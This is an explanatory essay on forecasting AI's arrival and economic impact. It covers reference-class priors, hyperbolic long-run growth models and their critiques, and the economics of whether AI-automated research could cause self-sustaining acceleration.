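Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, said in *Taboo “Outside View”* (2021) that he had heard people use “outside view” for almost anything, including extending a trend, deferring to experts and rejecting an idea because it sounds like science fiction. He guessed that only about 20% of uses involved a reference class. The term still had the prestige it had gained from experiments on reference classes, so people could mistake a hunch for a tested method. He wanted people to stop saying “outside view”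 and name the method they were using.

A reviewer objected that misuse is no reason to give up a term, since people also misuse words like "truth", and said that remembering to take the outside view had often improved his own judgement. Another reader still found it useful to distinguish arguments based on patterns from arguments based on mechanisms. Kokotajlo called the reviewer's more moderate advice sensible but stood by his own. By Kokotajlo's distinction, the critics' list of failed forecasts is only an analogy until someone also counts the successful ones.

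Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that the dispute over whether AI will transform society is mainly about how people understand history, and only secondarily about the technology. One of their examples is the American historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 derived a "Law of Acceleration" for technology in general from the rate at which coal output was doubling. By 1909 he expected progress to become "a straight line to infinity" no later than 2025. This is a clear case of extrapolating from the technology of the day, since coal was the main fuel of his time.

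Fisher and Severini are right that technical knowledge of AI does not settle whether to compare it with electricity or with farming. But the dispute is also about whether AI will be able to do research without human help. People who agreed completely about the past could still disagree about that, and researchers can test it.

### Davidson's calculation

The most careful attempt to use reference classes for AI is *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), by Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy. Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and has since learned only how much effort went into the field each year and that nobody has built AGI. He asks what probability that person should give to AGI arriving by the end of 2036. By AGI he means software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

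He begins with a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace used to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. He treats each year as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of success. After n failures in a row, the rule puts the chance of success in the next trial at 1/(n + 2). With 64 failures by the end of 2020, the rule gives a chance of 1/66 for the next year and about 20% for at least one success in the 16 years to 2036.

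Davidson thinks this is much too high. Laplace's rule starts with a 50% chance of success in the first year and implies a 91% chance that the researchers of 1956 would have built AGI within ten years, which is implausible given the usual record of ambitious research projects. The result also depends on an arbitrary choice of how long each trial lasts. If trials last a month instead of a year, the 91% becomes 99%.

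He therefore uses a more general rule, in which the forecaster chooses the chance of success in the first year, 1/N. After n failures, the chance for the next year is

1/(N + n/v)

where v is a number that controls how quickly failure changes the estimate. A low v means that the forecaster was unsure to begin with and learns a lot from each failure. Davidson prefers a v of 1, which has a convenient consequence: the chance of success within the first N − 1 years is exactly 50%.

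To choose the first-year chance, he uses four reference classes.

| Reference class | First-year chance of AGI | Davidson's view of the class |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | About 1/300, or 1/50 on optimistic assumptions | Most informative |
| High-impact technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100 | Weakly informative |
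| Developments that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat informative |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least informative |

For the first class he listed 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years, then lowered his estimate because the list left out failures. The second class is a check: if the same reasoning implied that several world-changing technologies would arrive every decade, something would be wrong with the method. The third quantifies the common objection that AGI would change too much to be realistic, and assumes that history contains two transformations on that scale.

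Davidson considers mathematical conjectures the least relevant class, although they have the best data. He calls all four arguments fairly weak and says a reasonable person could differ from his figures by a factor of three or more. He settles on a first-year chance of 1/300, within a range from 1/1000 to 1/100.

If the first-year chance of AGI is 1/300, 64 years of failure lower the annual chance to 1/364, which gives a 4.2% chance of AGI by 2036. A first-year chance of 1/100 gives 8.9%, and 1/1000 gives 1.5%.

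The estimate rises if each trial is an amount of effort instead of a period of time. The number of researchers and the amount of computing power were both increasing quickly, so the years to 2036 would contain far more trials than the same number of earlier years. Davidson's central estimate was 8% when he counted the work of researchers and 15% when he counted computing power. He then combined the three methods, giving each a starting weight of 30% and putting the remaining 10% on AGI being impossible. This gave an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%, and a 20% chance by 2100.

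One reader of *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, an illustrated guide to the model, called the model useless because there is no clear "first trial" at building AGI, let alone one that can be given a probability. Davidson had anticipated something like this objection, and he does not claim that research consists of separate trials with a fixed chance of success. He also tried models in which researchers must complete several steps in order, and after a few decades their yearly chances were within a factor of two of those in his main model. The objection is stronger against the choice of 1/300, which rests on judgement rather than data.

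The calculation is most useful for showing that past failure is weak evidence against AGI arriving soon. Sixty-four years without AGI reduce an initial annual chance of 1/300 by less than a fifth. Someone could put the chance of AGI by 2036 much below 5% only if they had believed, before the research began, that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

Davidson's 8% should be read as a forecast from March 2021, before most people had used a language model, and not as an estimate for today. He deliberately left out evidence of how close AI was to human ability. He noted that this made his near-term figures too high, since the systems of the day were nowhere near AGI. The same omission now probably makes them too low. If each year counts as one trial, the calculation leaves out AI's progress from 2021 to 2025 and includes only the fact that AGI did not arrive, which lowers the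 annual chance from 1/364 to 1/369.

### How much the weights matter

Davidson estimated when AGI will arrive. Forecasters can use the same approach to estimate its effects, by taking a weighted average across reference classes. The following example uses invented numbers to show how this works.

Suppose a technology like electricity has a 1% chance of causing explosive growth, and an event like the Industrial Revolution has a 30% chance. Someone who gives the second class a weight of 10% gets an overall chance of 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 30%, or 3.9%. The table also shows the result if the 30% is raised to 60%.

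| Weight on "like the Industrial Revolution" | Chance of explosive growth if that class gives 30% | Chance if that class gives 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.9% | 6.9% |
| 50% | 15.5% | 30.5% |
| 90% | 27.1% | 54.1% |

Doubling the 30% chance within the second class at most doubles the answer, while raising the weight on that class from 10% to 90% multiplies it by seven or eight. Doubling the 1% for electricity adds less than one percentage point in every row. The answer is roughly the weight multiplied by the 30%, so the two are equally important in principle, but the weight matters more in practice because people disagree about it far more. A supporter of the normal-technology view might put it near zero, and a supporter of the transformative-AI view near one.

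Historical data can help estimate the percentages within each class, but only a little when a class has two or three members. The weight given to each class is a judgement about what kind of thing AI is, and two people who know the same history could still choose 10% and 90% for the same class.

But new evidence can change the weight. Suppose the person who started at 10% sees AI do something that is four times as likely if AI resembles the Industrial Revolution as if it resembles electricity. The odds rise from 1:9 to 4:9, so the new weight is about 31%. Using the 60% column, the chance of explosive growth rises from 6.9% to about 19%. Arguing over another historical parallel would be unlikely to change anyone's estimate that much.

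The Industrial Revolution permanently raised the growth rate of the world economy, so sceptics cannot say that such changes never happen. But a technology that helps to improve itself will not necessarily take off. Engelbart's team used its own tools to build better tools and still faded away. Which past event is the best comparison for AI depends mostly on whether AI will remain a tool that human researchers use or will do their work itself. That question did not arise with electricity, so answering it requires studying how research works and how much of it AI can do.

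## Does the long record of growth point to an economic explosion?

Forecasters can avoid choosing a single past event by fitting a curve to the whole history of population or economic output. Several people have tried this since 1960, and most of their curves reach infinity at some date in the 21st century. Nobody expects infinite output, but if growth tends to speed up as the economy gets larger, explosive growth would continue an old pattern.

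### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Under exponential growth, a quantity rises by the same percentage every year, so it always takes the same time to double. Under hyperbolic growth, the percentage itself rises as the quantity gets larger. One equation covers both:

growth rate of y = s × y^B

Here s is a constant, and B is the elasticity of the growth rate with respect to size: if y is 1% larger, it grows about B% faster. When B is zero, the growth rate is always s and growth is exponential. When B is above zero, y reaches infinity at a finite date. If y is now growing at a rate g, the time left is

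1 / (B × g)

With B at 1, a quantity growing at 2% a year would become infinite in 50 years. The table shows two quantities that both start at 100 and at first grow by 1% a year.

| Year | Exponential | Hyperbolic (B = 1) | Growth rate of the hyperbolic quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 1% |
| 50 | 165 | 200 | 2% |
| 75 | 212 | 400 | 4% |
| 90 | 246 | 1,000 | 10% |
| 99 | 269 | 10,000 | 100% |
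| 100 | 272 | Infinite | – |

Halfway through, the two are still fairly close, and noisy data would make them hard to tell apart. Almost all the difference appears near the end.

### The doomsday formula

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, applied this idea to world population. The three worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois. They collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and fitted the formula

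N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the year. The formula typically came within about 7% of their estimates. Its denominator reaches zero in mid-November 2026, give or take five and a half years, and they named the day as Friday 13 November, which was von Foerster's birthday. They claimed that Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30.

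The table compares the formula with later population figures. DeLong (1998) gives the estimates up to 1950. The figure for 2023 comes from the physicist Victor Yakovenko, who refitted the curve in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025).

| Year | Formula | Population |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 million | 170 million |
| 1500 | 360 million | 425 million |
| 1900 | 1.5 billion | 1.8 billion |
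| 1950 | 2.4 billion | 2.5 billion |
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | About 3 billion |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | About 6 billion |
| 2020 | 27 billion | About 8 billion |
| 2023 | 47 billion | 8.1 billion |

World population has reached only a little over 8 billion instead of approaching infinity. According to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday* (2026), it fell behind the formula only around 1993. The growth rate had peaked much earlier, at 2.1% in 1968, and then fell by half, while the formula required it to keep rising, from 1.5% in 1960 to 3.7% in 2000 and 14% in 2020. For about 25 years after the peak, anyone who checked only the total population would have thought the forecast was doing well.

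Von Foerster and his co-authors did not think the curve had to continue. They wanted governments to hold population steady, and calculated that this would mean cutting the birth rate to about half its 1960 level. The global birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was then, mostly because people chose to have smaller families, which the formula did not account for.

### More people, more ideas

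Biologists usually expect crowding to slow a population's growth, as it does for fruit flies in a milk bottle. Von Foerster and colleagues argued that humans are different because they can communicate, so a larger population can cooperate more effectively against nature and grow faster.

The economist Michael Kremer turned this into a theory of growth in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). He started from the fact that any number of people can use the same idea at once. A farmer who copies a better plough does not take it away from its inventor. If each person has a small chance of inventing something, a larger population will produce more inventions, and everyone will benefit from each one.

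Kremer combined this with Thomas Malthus's theory that the level of technology limits the size of the population. Better farming feeds more children, and the population grows until people are about as poor as before. *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch* (Ashraf and Galor, 2011) describes the expected result as a larger population that is not significantly richer.

In the simplest version, technology improves at a rate proportional to the number of people, and the number of people is proportional to the level of technology. Population then grows at a rate proportional to its size, which is hyperbolic growth with B equal to 1. Kremer found that population had followed this pattern for most of history. He also compared societies that had no contact with one another, and found that technology advanced faster in those that started with more people. This comparison is better evidence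 for the mechanism than a fitted curve, although there are few such societies and they also differed in ways other than population.

The same feedback can work through output. David Roodman, then at Open Philanthropy, gives an example in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). Suppose an economy has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation it invests enough to double all four. Doubling the labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling the technology doubles it again, to 4. The economy now has four times as much to invest, so each input grows by four units instead of one, from 2 to 6. Each has tripled, so output rises ninefold, to 36. Growth keeps speeding up because technology multiplies what the other three inputs produce.

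As countries become rich, families become smaller, a change called the demographic transition. This broke the part of this loop in which more output led to more people. The world average fell from about five births per woman in the early 1950s to about two and a half in the late 2010s. One explanation is that modern industry rewards education, so parents have fewer children and spend more on each. Larger families would have kept the loop going only for a while, because humans cannot reproduce fast enough to keep up with an economy that doubles every few years.

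Output kept growing after the loop broke because income per person continued to rise. In the United States, income per person has grown by about 1.7% a year since 1820, while population growth has fallen to a quarter of its earlier rate. So growth stopped accelerating, which is roughly what one would expect from Kremer's mechanism.

### Hanson's sequence of modes

Robin Hanson's debate with Yudkowsky was partly about this history. His paper *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes* (1998, revised 2000) divides two million years of world output into three exponential "modes" (hunting, farming and industry) instead of fitting a single accelerating curve. A faster mode begins as a tiny part of the economy and goes unnoticed until it outgrows the slower one. He estimates that each mode grew about a hundred times faster than the one before, and multiplied world output by a few hundred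 before the next one took over.

The economy of the 1990s was doubling about every 15 years. A growth mode a hundred times faster would double it in about 55 days, and in 1998 Hanson thought such a mode might appear within a century. Earlier, in June of that year, his message *Long-Run Growth Trends* had suggested a doubling time of between one month and four years, starting within about 50 years. The range is wide because there have been only two changes of mode to learn from, and Hanson wrote that the pattern only "weakly suggests" another.

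If growth comes in modes, steady growth since 1960 is no evidence against a future explosion, because growth within a mode is always steady. This also makes Hanson's theory hard to test, since it allows centuries of ordinary growth followed by a sudden change.

### Roodman's model

Roodman's technical paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), is the most careful attempt to fit one curve to economic history. He used estimates of gross world product, the total output of the world economy, from 10,000 BC to 2019. He also added chance to the model, using mathematics that economists had developed for pricing stock options. In rough form, his equation is

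growth rate = s × y^B + δ + random shock

where y is gross world product and δ allows for wear and loss, such as skills that people forget. A shock such as a plague can delay all later growth, while an early invention can bring it forward. In one of his simulated histories the economy explodes by 3000 BC, and in others it has still not done so by AD 5000.

Roodman's preferred estimate of B is 0.55, which means the growth rate doubles each time output multiplies by about 3.5. Starting from the output of 2019, the median date of the explosion is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. The chance that it never comes is about 1 in 10^69, assuming that the equation is right and will stay right, which Roodman does not believe. He had hoped that adding randomness to the model would make infinite output merely possible, rather than almost certain. He calls the result a paradox, because the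 model describes the past well but predicts an impossible future.

Other versions of his data give medians from 2041 to 2060. A fit to population alone gives 2175. When he fitted the equation to income per person, the typical simulated history exploded before 6600 BC, so the model fails on income per person.

Roodman's model also overpredicts recent growth. Since 1960, actual output has been lower and lower within the model's predicted range. Tom Davidson found that the model's median forecast for growth in 2020 was 7%. World growth had averaged about 3.5% over the previous 20 years, and growth in the richest countries was closer to 2%.

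The predicted date depends heavily on the growth rate used. With B at 0.55, the formula for the time left puts the explosion 26 years away, or about 2046, if growth is 7%. It gives 52 years if growth is 3.5%, and 91 years if growth is 2%. If growth stays at 3.5%, the formula will always put the explosion 52 years ahead. Davidson made a fuller adjustment and looked at when growth would reach 30% a year. The median date moved from 2043 to about 2075 when he started from 3.5% growth, and to 2110 or later when he started from 2%.

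Roodman's stronger argument is theoretical. The standard growth model, which Robert Solow developed in the 1950s, produces steady growth because Solow assumed that technology and labour grow at fixed rates set outside the model. When Roodman let output affect every input, the modelled economy almost always decayed or exploded instead of growing steadily. On this view, the steady growth of the past century needs explaining at least as much as the earlier acceleration.

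Davidson once accepted this argument but came to think that other models explain the record better. *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (Jones 1999), for example, describes an economy in which living standards barely change for thousands of years and then rise dramatically in less than two centuries. In such models, each advance in technology takes more research than the last, so a steadily growing number of researchers produces steady growth. The models can therefore explain why growth accelerated while higher output led to more people, and why it was steady afterwards. They also imply that growth will slow when population levels off, unless something else takes over the research.

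### How good are the ancient data?

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher who reviewed this work in 2020, objected that the early data are too uncertain to tell whether growth followed a smooth curve or a few sudden jumps.

Most of the figures come from a population atlas that Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones published in 1978. They wrote that "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." The economic historian Angus Maddison drew heavily on the atlas for the period before 1500, according to What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023). Kremer also used the atlas, DeLong used Kremer's figures, and Hanson (2000) used DeLong's. Because their results share a source, agreement among them is not independent confirmation.

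The early output figures are weaker still. Roodman's value for 10,000 BC is 4 million people multiplied by $400 a year, an estimate of the least a person could live on. DeLong filled gaps in the income record with a relationship between income and population growth that held from about 1850 to 1950. So for most of history, the output estimates largely follow the population estimates.

DeLong's population figures do not show a smooth acceleration either. The growth rates below follow from his totals.

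| Period | Population at the start | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000–1000 BC | 4 million | 0.03% |
| 1000 BC–AD 1 | 50 million | 0.12% |
| 1–1000 | 170 million | 0.04% |
| 1000–1500 | 265 million | 0.09% |
| 1500–1750 | 425 million | 0.21% |
| 1750–1850 | 720 million | 0.51% |
| 1850–1900 | 1.2 billion | 0.81% |
| 1900–1950 | 1.8 billion | 0.66% |
| 1950–1998 | 2.5 billion | 1.8% |

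There were more than three times as many people in AD 1 as in 1000 BC, so on Kremer's theory population should have grown about three times as fast in the millennium after AD 1 as in the one before. Instead, it grew about a third as fast. The fall of Rome and a few plagues might explain the slowdown, and Roodman added random shocks like these to his model. But nearly all the clear acceleration comes after 1500. When Garfinkel tested the data up to 1700, he could not rule out plain exponential growth.

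Defenders of the smooth curve can reply that single millennia are too noisy and that longer periods make a better comparison. Population grew by about 0.04% a year in the 10,000 years before AD 1 and by about 0.06% a year from then until 1500. This small acceleration disappears if 230 million people were alive in AD 1 instead of 170 million, and some modern estimates are that high.

Roodman checked whether errors in the ancient data could distort his model's results. He reran the model with all the estimates of output raised, and again with all of them lowered, by a factor of up to 2.7 for the oldest. The median date moved only between 2043 and 2050, so it does not depend much on the exact level of ancient output. But he moved all the old figures in the same direction each time, so the test does not show whether the curve was smooth.

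### One curve or one jump?

Garfinkel suspected that the Industrial Revolution accounts for most of the apparent pattern. Farming societies got their energy from plants and animals, had few educated people and did almost no organised research. Once those limits were gone, growth could rise to a new level and stay there. If so, the world has had only one major acceleration since farming began, and a smooth curve fitted to the whole record will wrongly make the acceleration look continuous.

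Roodman's own tests give this some support. When he fitted the model only to data up to 1700, output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of its forecasts. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, even after he added the earlier years to the data. He concluded that growth in the 19th century broke with the past.

Yakovenko found a similar break in population growth. He fitted one curve to the data from 10,000 BC to 1700 and a much steeper one to the data from 1700 to 2000, and he attributes the faster growth to industry and fossil fuels. The later curve reaches infinity in 2030, close to von Foerster's date, but the earlier one reaches it in 3130. If Elizabeth I had made her forecast from the earlier curve, she would have been wrong by about 1,100 years rather than 110.

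Since 2000, population has grown more slowly than even the later curve implies. Yakovenko replaces that curve, which rises to infinity, with one that peaks at 8.23 billion people in 2030 and falls to 5.8 billion by 2062. His description of the past is more convincing than this forecast. The peak is only 2% above the 2023 population, and at a growth rate just under 1% a year the world would pass it within three years. The predicted fall comes from the symmetry of the curve he chose, not from data on births and deaths. Most demographers expect population to keep growing for decades.

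Garfinkel thought that, given how bad the data are, a few great jumps were at least as plausible as a smooth curve, though he did not claim to have disproved the curve. An explosion is still possible if growth comes in jumps. Hanson's version of history consists of jumps, and it gives a more extreme forecast than Roodman's. But Garfinkel's objection removes the grounds for saying that an explosion is due. If acceleration is continuous, the last 60 years are a pause that should end, but if it comes in rare jumps, each with its own causes, a forecaster has to show what would cause the next one.

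### Growth by addition

The economist Thomas Philippon doubts that growth is even exponential. In *Additive Growth* (2023) he studied total factor productivity, the amount an economy produces from given quantities of labour and capital. He found that across countries and periods it grows by a roughly constant amount each year, rather than by a constant percentage, as economists normally assume. If productivity starts at 100 and gains 2 points a year, it grows by 2% at first, but by only 1% once it has reached 200.

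Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive*, repeated the comparison with a statistical method that let them begin by assuming additive growth was unlikely. The data still favoured additive growth. They also found that professional forecasts of productivity fit the additive pattern better than the exponential one.

This counts against the idea that growth speeds up simply because the economy gets larger. Hyperbolic growth requires the percentage growth rate to rise with the size of the economy, and here it falls. But Philippon also found that the yearly gain became larger around 1650, 1830 and 1930. His theory does not rule out another such increase, and the past ones look rather like the jumps that Garfinkel describes. Output also depends on the supply of labour and capital, so it can grow faster if they do, and AI might increase the supply of something very like labour.

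### Turning money into researchers

In 2019 the blogger Scott Alexander, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, used this history to argue that the world had been heading for an economic singularity until around 1960. The time that world output took to double had been getting shorter, but then it stopped shrinking. He blamed the end of accelerating population growth. In his account, a farming society that grew richer had more children, some of whom invented things, while an industrial society that grows richer builds more machines, such as tractors, which can't invent anything.

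Alexander suggested that AI could repair the loop. If machines can do research, a society can buy more of them, and their discoveries will make it rich enough to buy still more. The machines would not need to be much cleverer than people, as long as they could do the same work and their number could rise with output, as the human population once did. Alexander called the argument very speculative and expected growth to meet some other bottleneck eventually.

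His account explains why growth sped up, why it stopped speeding up, and what would have to change for it to do so again. It is less convincing about how much the number of researchers matters. Rich countries have kept adding researchers since 1960 by sending more people to university, but their growth has stayed roughly steady. For growth to speed up again, the supply of researchers has to grow faster than research gets harder, a condition that growth theory can state exactly.

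Alexander's argument also weakens the case for using these curves to predict when AI will arrive. Davidson rejects the argument, made by some people, that AI must arrive by the 2040s because the curve points to an explosion then and only AI could cause one. He reads Roodman's model as assuming that more output leads to more people, which stopped being true around 1880 in the countries that industrialised first. Advanced AI might make something like that assumption true again, but until it does, the model doesn't apply and so can't be used to predict when that will happen.

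### Is fitting these curves the same mistake?

The long-run curves only partly repeat the mistake of extrapolating the technology of the day, since they cover thousands of years and do not depend on any one technology. But von Foerster and his co-authors fitted theirs when population was growing at close to its fastest rate ever and overpopulation was a leading worry. Like Henry Adams with coal, they extended the most striking growth of their time with a curve that reaches infinity.

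When growth is fast, such a curve nearly always reaches infinity soon, because the time left depends only on B and the current growth rate. If B is about 1 and growth is 2% a year, the curve reaches infinity in about 50 years. Kurzweil's critics complained that he projected curves without asking what produced them. The same complaint applies to a forecaster who takes the year 2047 from Roodman's model and ignores the fall in birth rates.

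Some people expect growth of 2% or 3% a year for the rest of the century because that is what they are used to. They are also extrapolating a trend, and a shorter one. Steady growth has lasted for about two centuries in the richest countries, and the number of researchers rose enormously during that time. If population levels off and nothing replaces human researchers, the theories that best explain those two centuries predict that growth will slow.

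Growth can accelerate when an economy can turn its output into more inventors. Farming societies could do this slowly, by feeding more people. Industrial societies largely lost the ability when families became smaller, and AI could restore it if machines can do research without waiting for human researchers. A forecaster who relies only on this mechanism cannot predict when that will happen or how fast growth would then be.

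The long record of growth also does not guarantee a good outcome. In one of Roodman's simulations, the economy draws on a stock of natural resources that slowly renews itself. Output takes off about a thousand years earlier than it does without that renewal, but the economy then uses up the resources and output falls to zero. Roodman points out that people would presumably react before that happened, which his equations do not allow. He takes the simulation as a sign that an economy with strong feedback is unstable and could collapse as well as explode.

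## Would a technology that automates research break the pattern?

The main reply to the critics is that AI might invent its own successors, which electricity, aircraft and nuclear power could not do. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966) gave this reply its best-known form. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make.

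The first step of this argument is sound, since a machine that beats people at every intellectual task must beat them at designing machines. But the explosion does not follow, because Good never showed how much better each new machine would be. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, calls the missing premise the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

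Chalmers gives several ways the thesis could fail. Intelligence might have an upper limit, or more intelligent systems might not be better designers. Returns might also diminish, so that a 10% gain in one generation leads to 5% in the next and 2.5% in the one after. If the gains kept halving, even an endless series of machines would end up only about 21% more intelligent than the one that started it. Chalmers still takes the argument seriously, partly because the thesis only has to hold long enough to take machines from slightly above human ability to far above it.

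### Earlier inventions that sped up invention

Technology has helped people invent for centuries. Microscopes and telescopes let scientists study things they could not otherwise see, and industrial laboratories made invention a salaried job. In 1957 the economist Zvi Griliches described hybrid corn as "the invention of a method of inventing", because breeders could use the technique to develop a new variety for each growing region. The closest precedent for AI is the computer chip. For decades, engineers have designed new chips with software that runs on existing ones, and nobody could now draw a modern chip by hand.

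AI may belong in this group. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation* (Cockburn, Henderson and Stern, 2018) suggested that AI's effect as a general-purpose "method of invention" might be even larger than its effect on the efficiency of the existing economy. The paper distinguished deep learning, which might help researchers in many fields, from robotics, which mainly automates existing work.

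But a new method of invention does not necessarily speed up growth. Tom Davidson notes in his 2021 report on explosive growth for Open Philanthropy that output per person in the leading economies has grown by about 2% a year since 1900. Those economies adopted the industrial laboratory, the electron microscope and the computer during that time. A regular supply of better research tools may have helped keep growth steady, and AI could be the next such tool.

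All the earlier tools left part of the work to people. Suppose software instantly does three-quarters of a chip designer's job. The designer finishes four times as fast, but improving the software at those same tasks won't make the designer any faster. If software can do the whole job, a company can add designers by buying more chips, and an improvement to the software improves all of them at once. The supply of researchers then depends on investment instead of the number of educated people. Scott Alexander thought AI might restart the old growth of farming societies in this way.

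*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines research as automatable once AI can, on its own and at equal cost, make technological improvements at least equivalent to those human researchers make. Companies might still employ people after that because of regulation or slow adoption. Automation would not guarantee explosive progress either, since each improvement might be harder to make than the last.

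### When does research speed itself up?

Chalmers quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's 1996 version of an old argument about computer speed, which Yudkowsky later marked as obsolete. In it, researchers need two years of work to double the speed of computers. If AI researchers run on those computers, they will work twice as fast after the first doubling, so the second will take one year, the third six months, and so on, with speed becoming infinite within four years.

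This assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of work. If each took twice as much work as the one before, the faster researchers would still need two years for each doubling. If each took three times as much, the second doubling would take three years and the third four and a half. So progress accelerates only if the researchers' speed grows faster than the work each doubling requires.

Economists express this with elasticities, like the B in the long-run growth curves. If a laboratory hires 1% more researchers and makes 0.5% more discoveries while its other inputs stay the same, the elasticity of discoveries with respect to researchers is 0.5.

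In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed a model of research that can be written as

new ideas per year = L^λ × A^φ

where L is the number of researchers and A is the stock of existing ideas. The elasticity φ combines two opposing effects. Old ideas help researchers find new ones, but the easiest discoveries have already gone. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate of A = L^λ × A^(φ − 1)

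With a fixed number of researchers, growth slows as ideas accumulate if φ is below 1, stays constant if φ is exactly 1, and speeds up if φ is above 1. This relationship has the same form as the equation for the long-run growth curves, with B equal to φ − 1.

Old ideas can therefore help researchers a great deal without making growth accelerate. Suppose φ is 0.5. Once the stock of ideas has quadrupled, the same number of researchers find twice as many new ideas each year. But the stock is four times as large, so its growth rate has halved.

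The evidence suggests that φ is below 1 for human research. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found that the number of researchers needed to keep doubling the density of computer chips had grown more than 18-fold since the early 1970s. They found that research productivity was falling everywhere they looked. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2022) adds that a billion dollars of medical research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty drugs approved by American regulators in the 1950s, but to less than one by the 2000s.

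Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without putting anything back. The fish that are easy to catch go first, so even a better angler is left with the harder ones. He concludes that AI systems doing research would also become less productive over time, because the decline comes from the problems and not from the people working on them.

He is probably right about the cause, but his conclusion doesn't rule out an explosion. Chips doubled in density about 21 times between 1971 and 2014. If the research needed for each doubling rose 18-fold over that period, each doubling took only about a seventh more research than the last. In Yudkowsky's example the researchers get twice as fast each time, so the second doubling would take about 14 months instead of 24. By this measure, the best-known case of ideas getting harder to find would have passed the test for acceleration if chips could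 have designed chips without engineers. (A real chip industry would also need new factories, which faster designers cannot simply think into existence.)

### Adding AI to the loop

In AI, the stock of ideas is roughly the level of algorithmic efficiency, which measures how little training compute a developer needs to reach a given capability. In the basic model of Cunningham and colleagues, algorithmic efficiency has a direct effect on future research, which φ already measures. It also has an indirect effect, because better algorithms produce more capable AI from the same compute, and more capable AI helps to find better algorithms.

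The strength of this second effect is the product of two elasticities. If a 1% improvement in algorithms makes AI 2% more capable, and each 1% of capability raises the rate of algorithmic improvement by 0.3%, the effect is 2 × 0.3, or 0.6. Progress accelerates if

φ + (a × b) > 1

where a is the elasticity of algorithmic improvement with respect to AI capability, and b is the elasticity of capability with respect to algorithmic efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration, because it would continue even if human labour, training compute and other outside inputs stopped growing. It is a weaker condition than the one they set for an intelligence explosion, in which capability reaches infinity at a finite date.

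The table uses invented numbers to compare three cases. In each, φ is 0.5, b is 2, and algorithmic efficiency initially grows at 50% a year, compounded continuously. The cases differ only in a, the contribution of AI to research.

| | a = 0.2 | a = 0.25 | a = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total elasticity | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Growth rate at the start | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Growth rate after a tenfold gain | 40% | 50% | 63% |
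| Growth rate after a thousandfold gain | 25% | 50% | 100% |
| Time taken to gain a thousandfold | 20 years | 14 years | 10 years |

In all three cases efficiency rises tenfold in roughly four to five years, so it would be hard to tell from a few years of noisy data which side of the threshold AI was on. Crossing the threshold need not cause anything dramatic. The curve reaches infinity after 20 years if the total elasticity is 1.1, and after two years if it is 2. Forecasters who expect a decade of progress in a year are therefore claiming that the loop is, or will become, much stronger than acceleration requires.

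The elasticities may also change over time. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be better at improving some parts of model training than others, which could produce a "growth spurt" that ends when those parts approach their limits. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

### Is AI past the threshold?

In September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues, a group of economists at METR and several universities, published a rough estimate of where AI stands. They rearranged the condition so that three numbers, multiplied together, must come to more than 1:

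return to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of capability to algorithmic efficiency > 1

The return to research is the percentage by which algorithmic efficiency eventually rises for each 1% increase in research effort, after allowing for ideas getting harder to find. One estimate uses past growth rates. Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so have research inputs, with staff at the leading companies growing two- to threefold a year and the supply of AI chips about 3.3-fold. Dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of the inputs gives a return of about 1.

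They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score, and treated each extra point as the same proportional increase in capability. By comparing models, they estimated an elasticity of capability with respect to training compute of about 6.5. They then assumed that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute. On that estimate, tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about 7 points to a model's score.

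They had almost no evidence for the remaining number, the effect of AI capability on research effort, so they calculated how large it would have to be for progress to become self-sustaining. Each extra point on the index would have to make AI research about 15% more productive, since 1 ÷ 6.5 is about 0.15. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so the condition would hold at Anthropic if replacing Opus 4.7 with Opus 4.8 made its research about 15% more productive.

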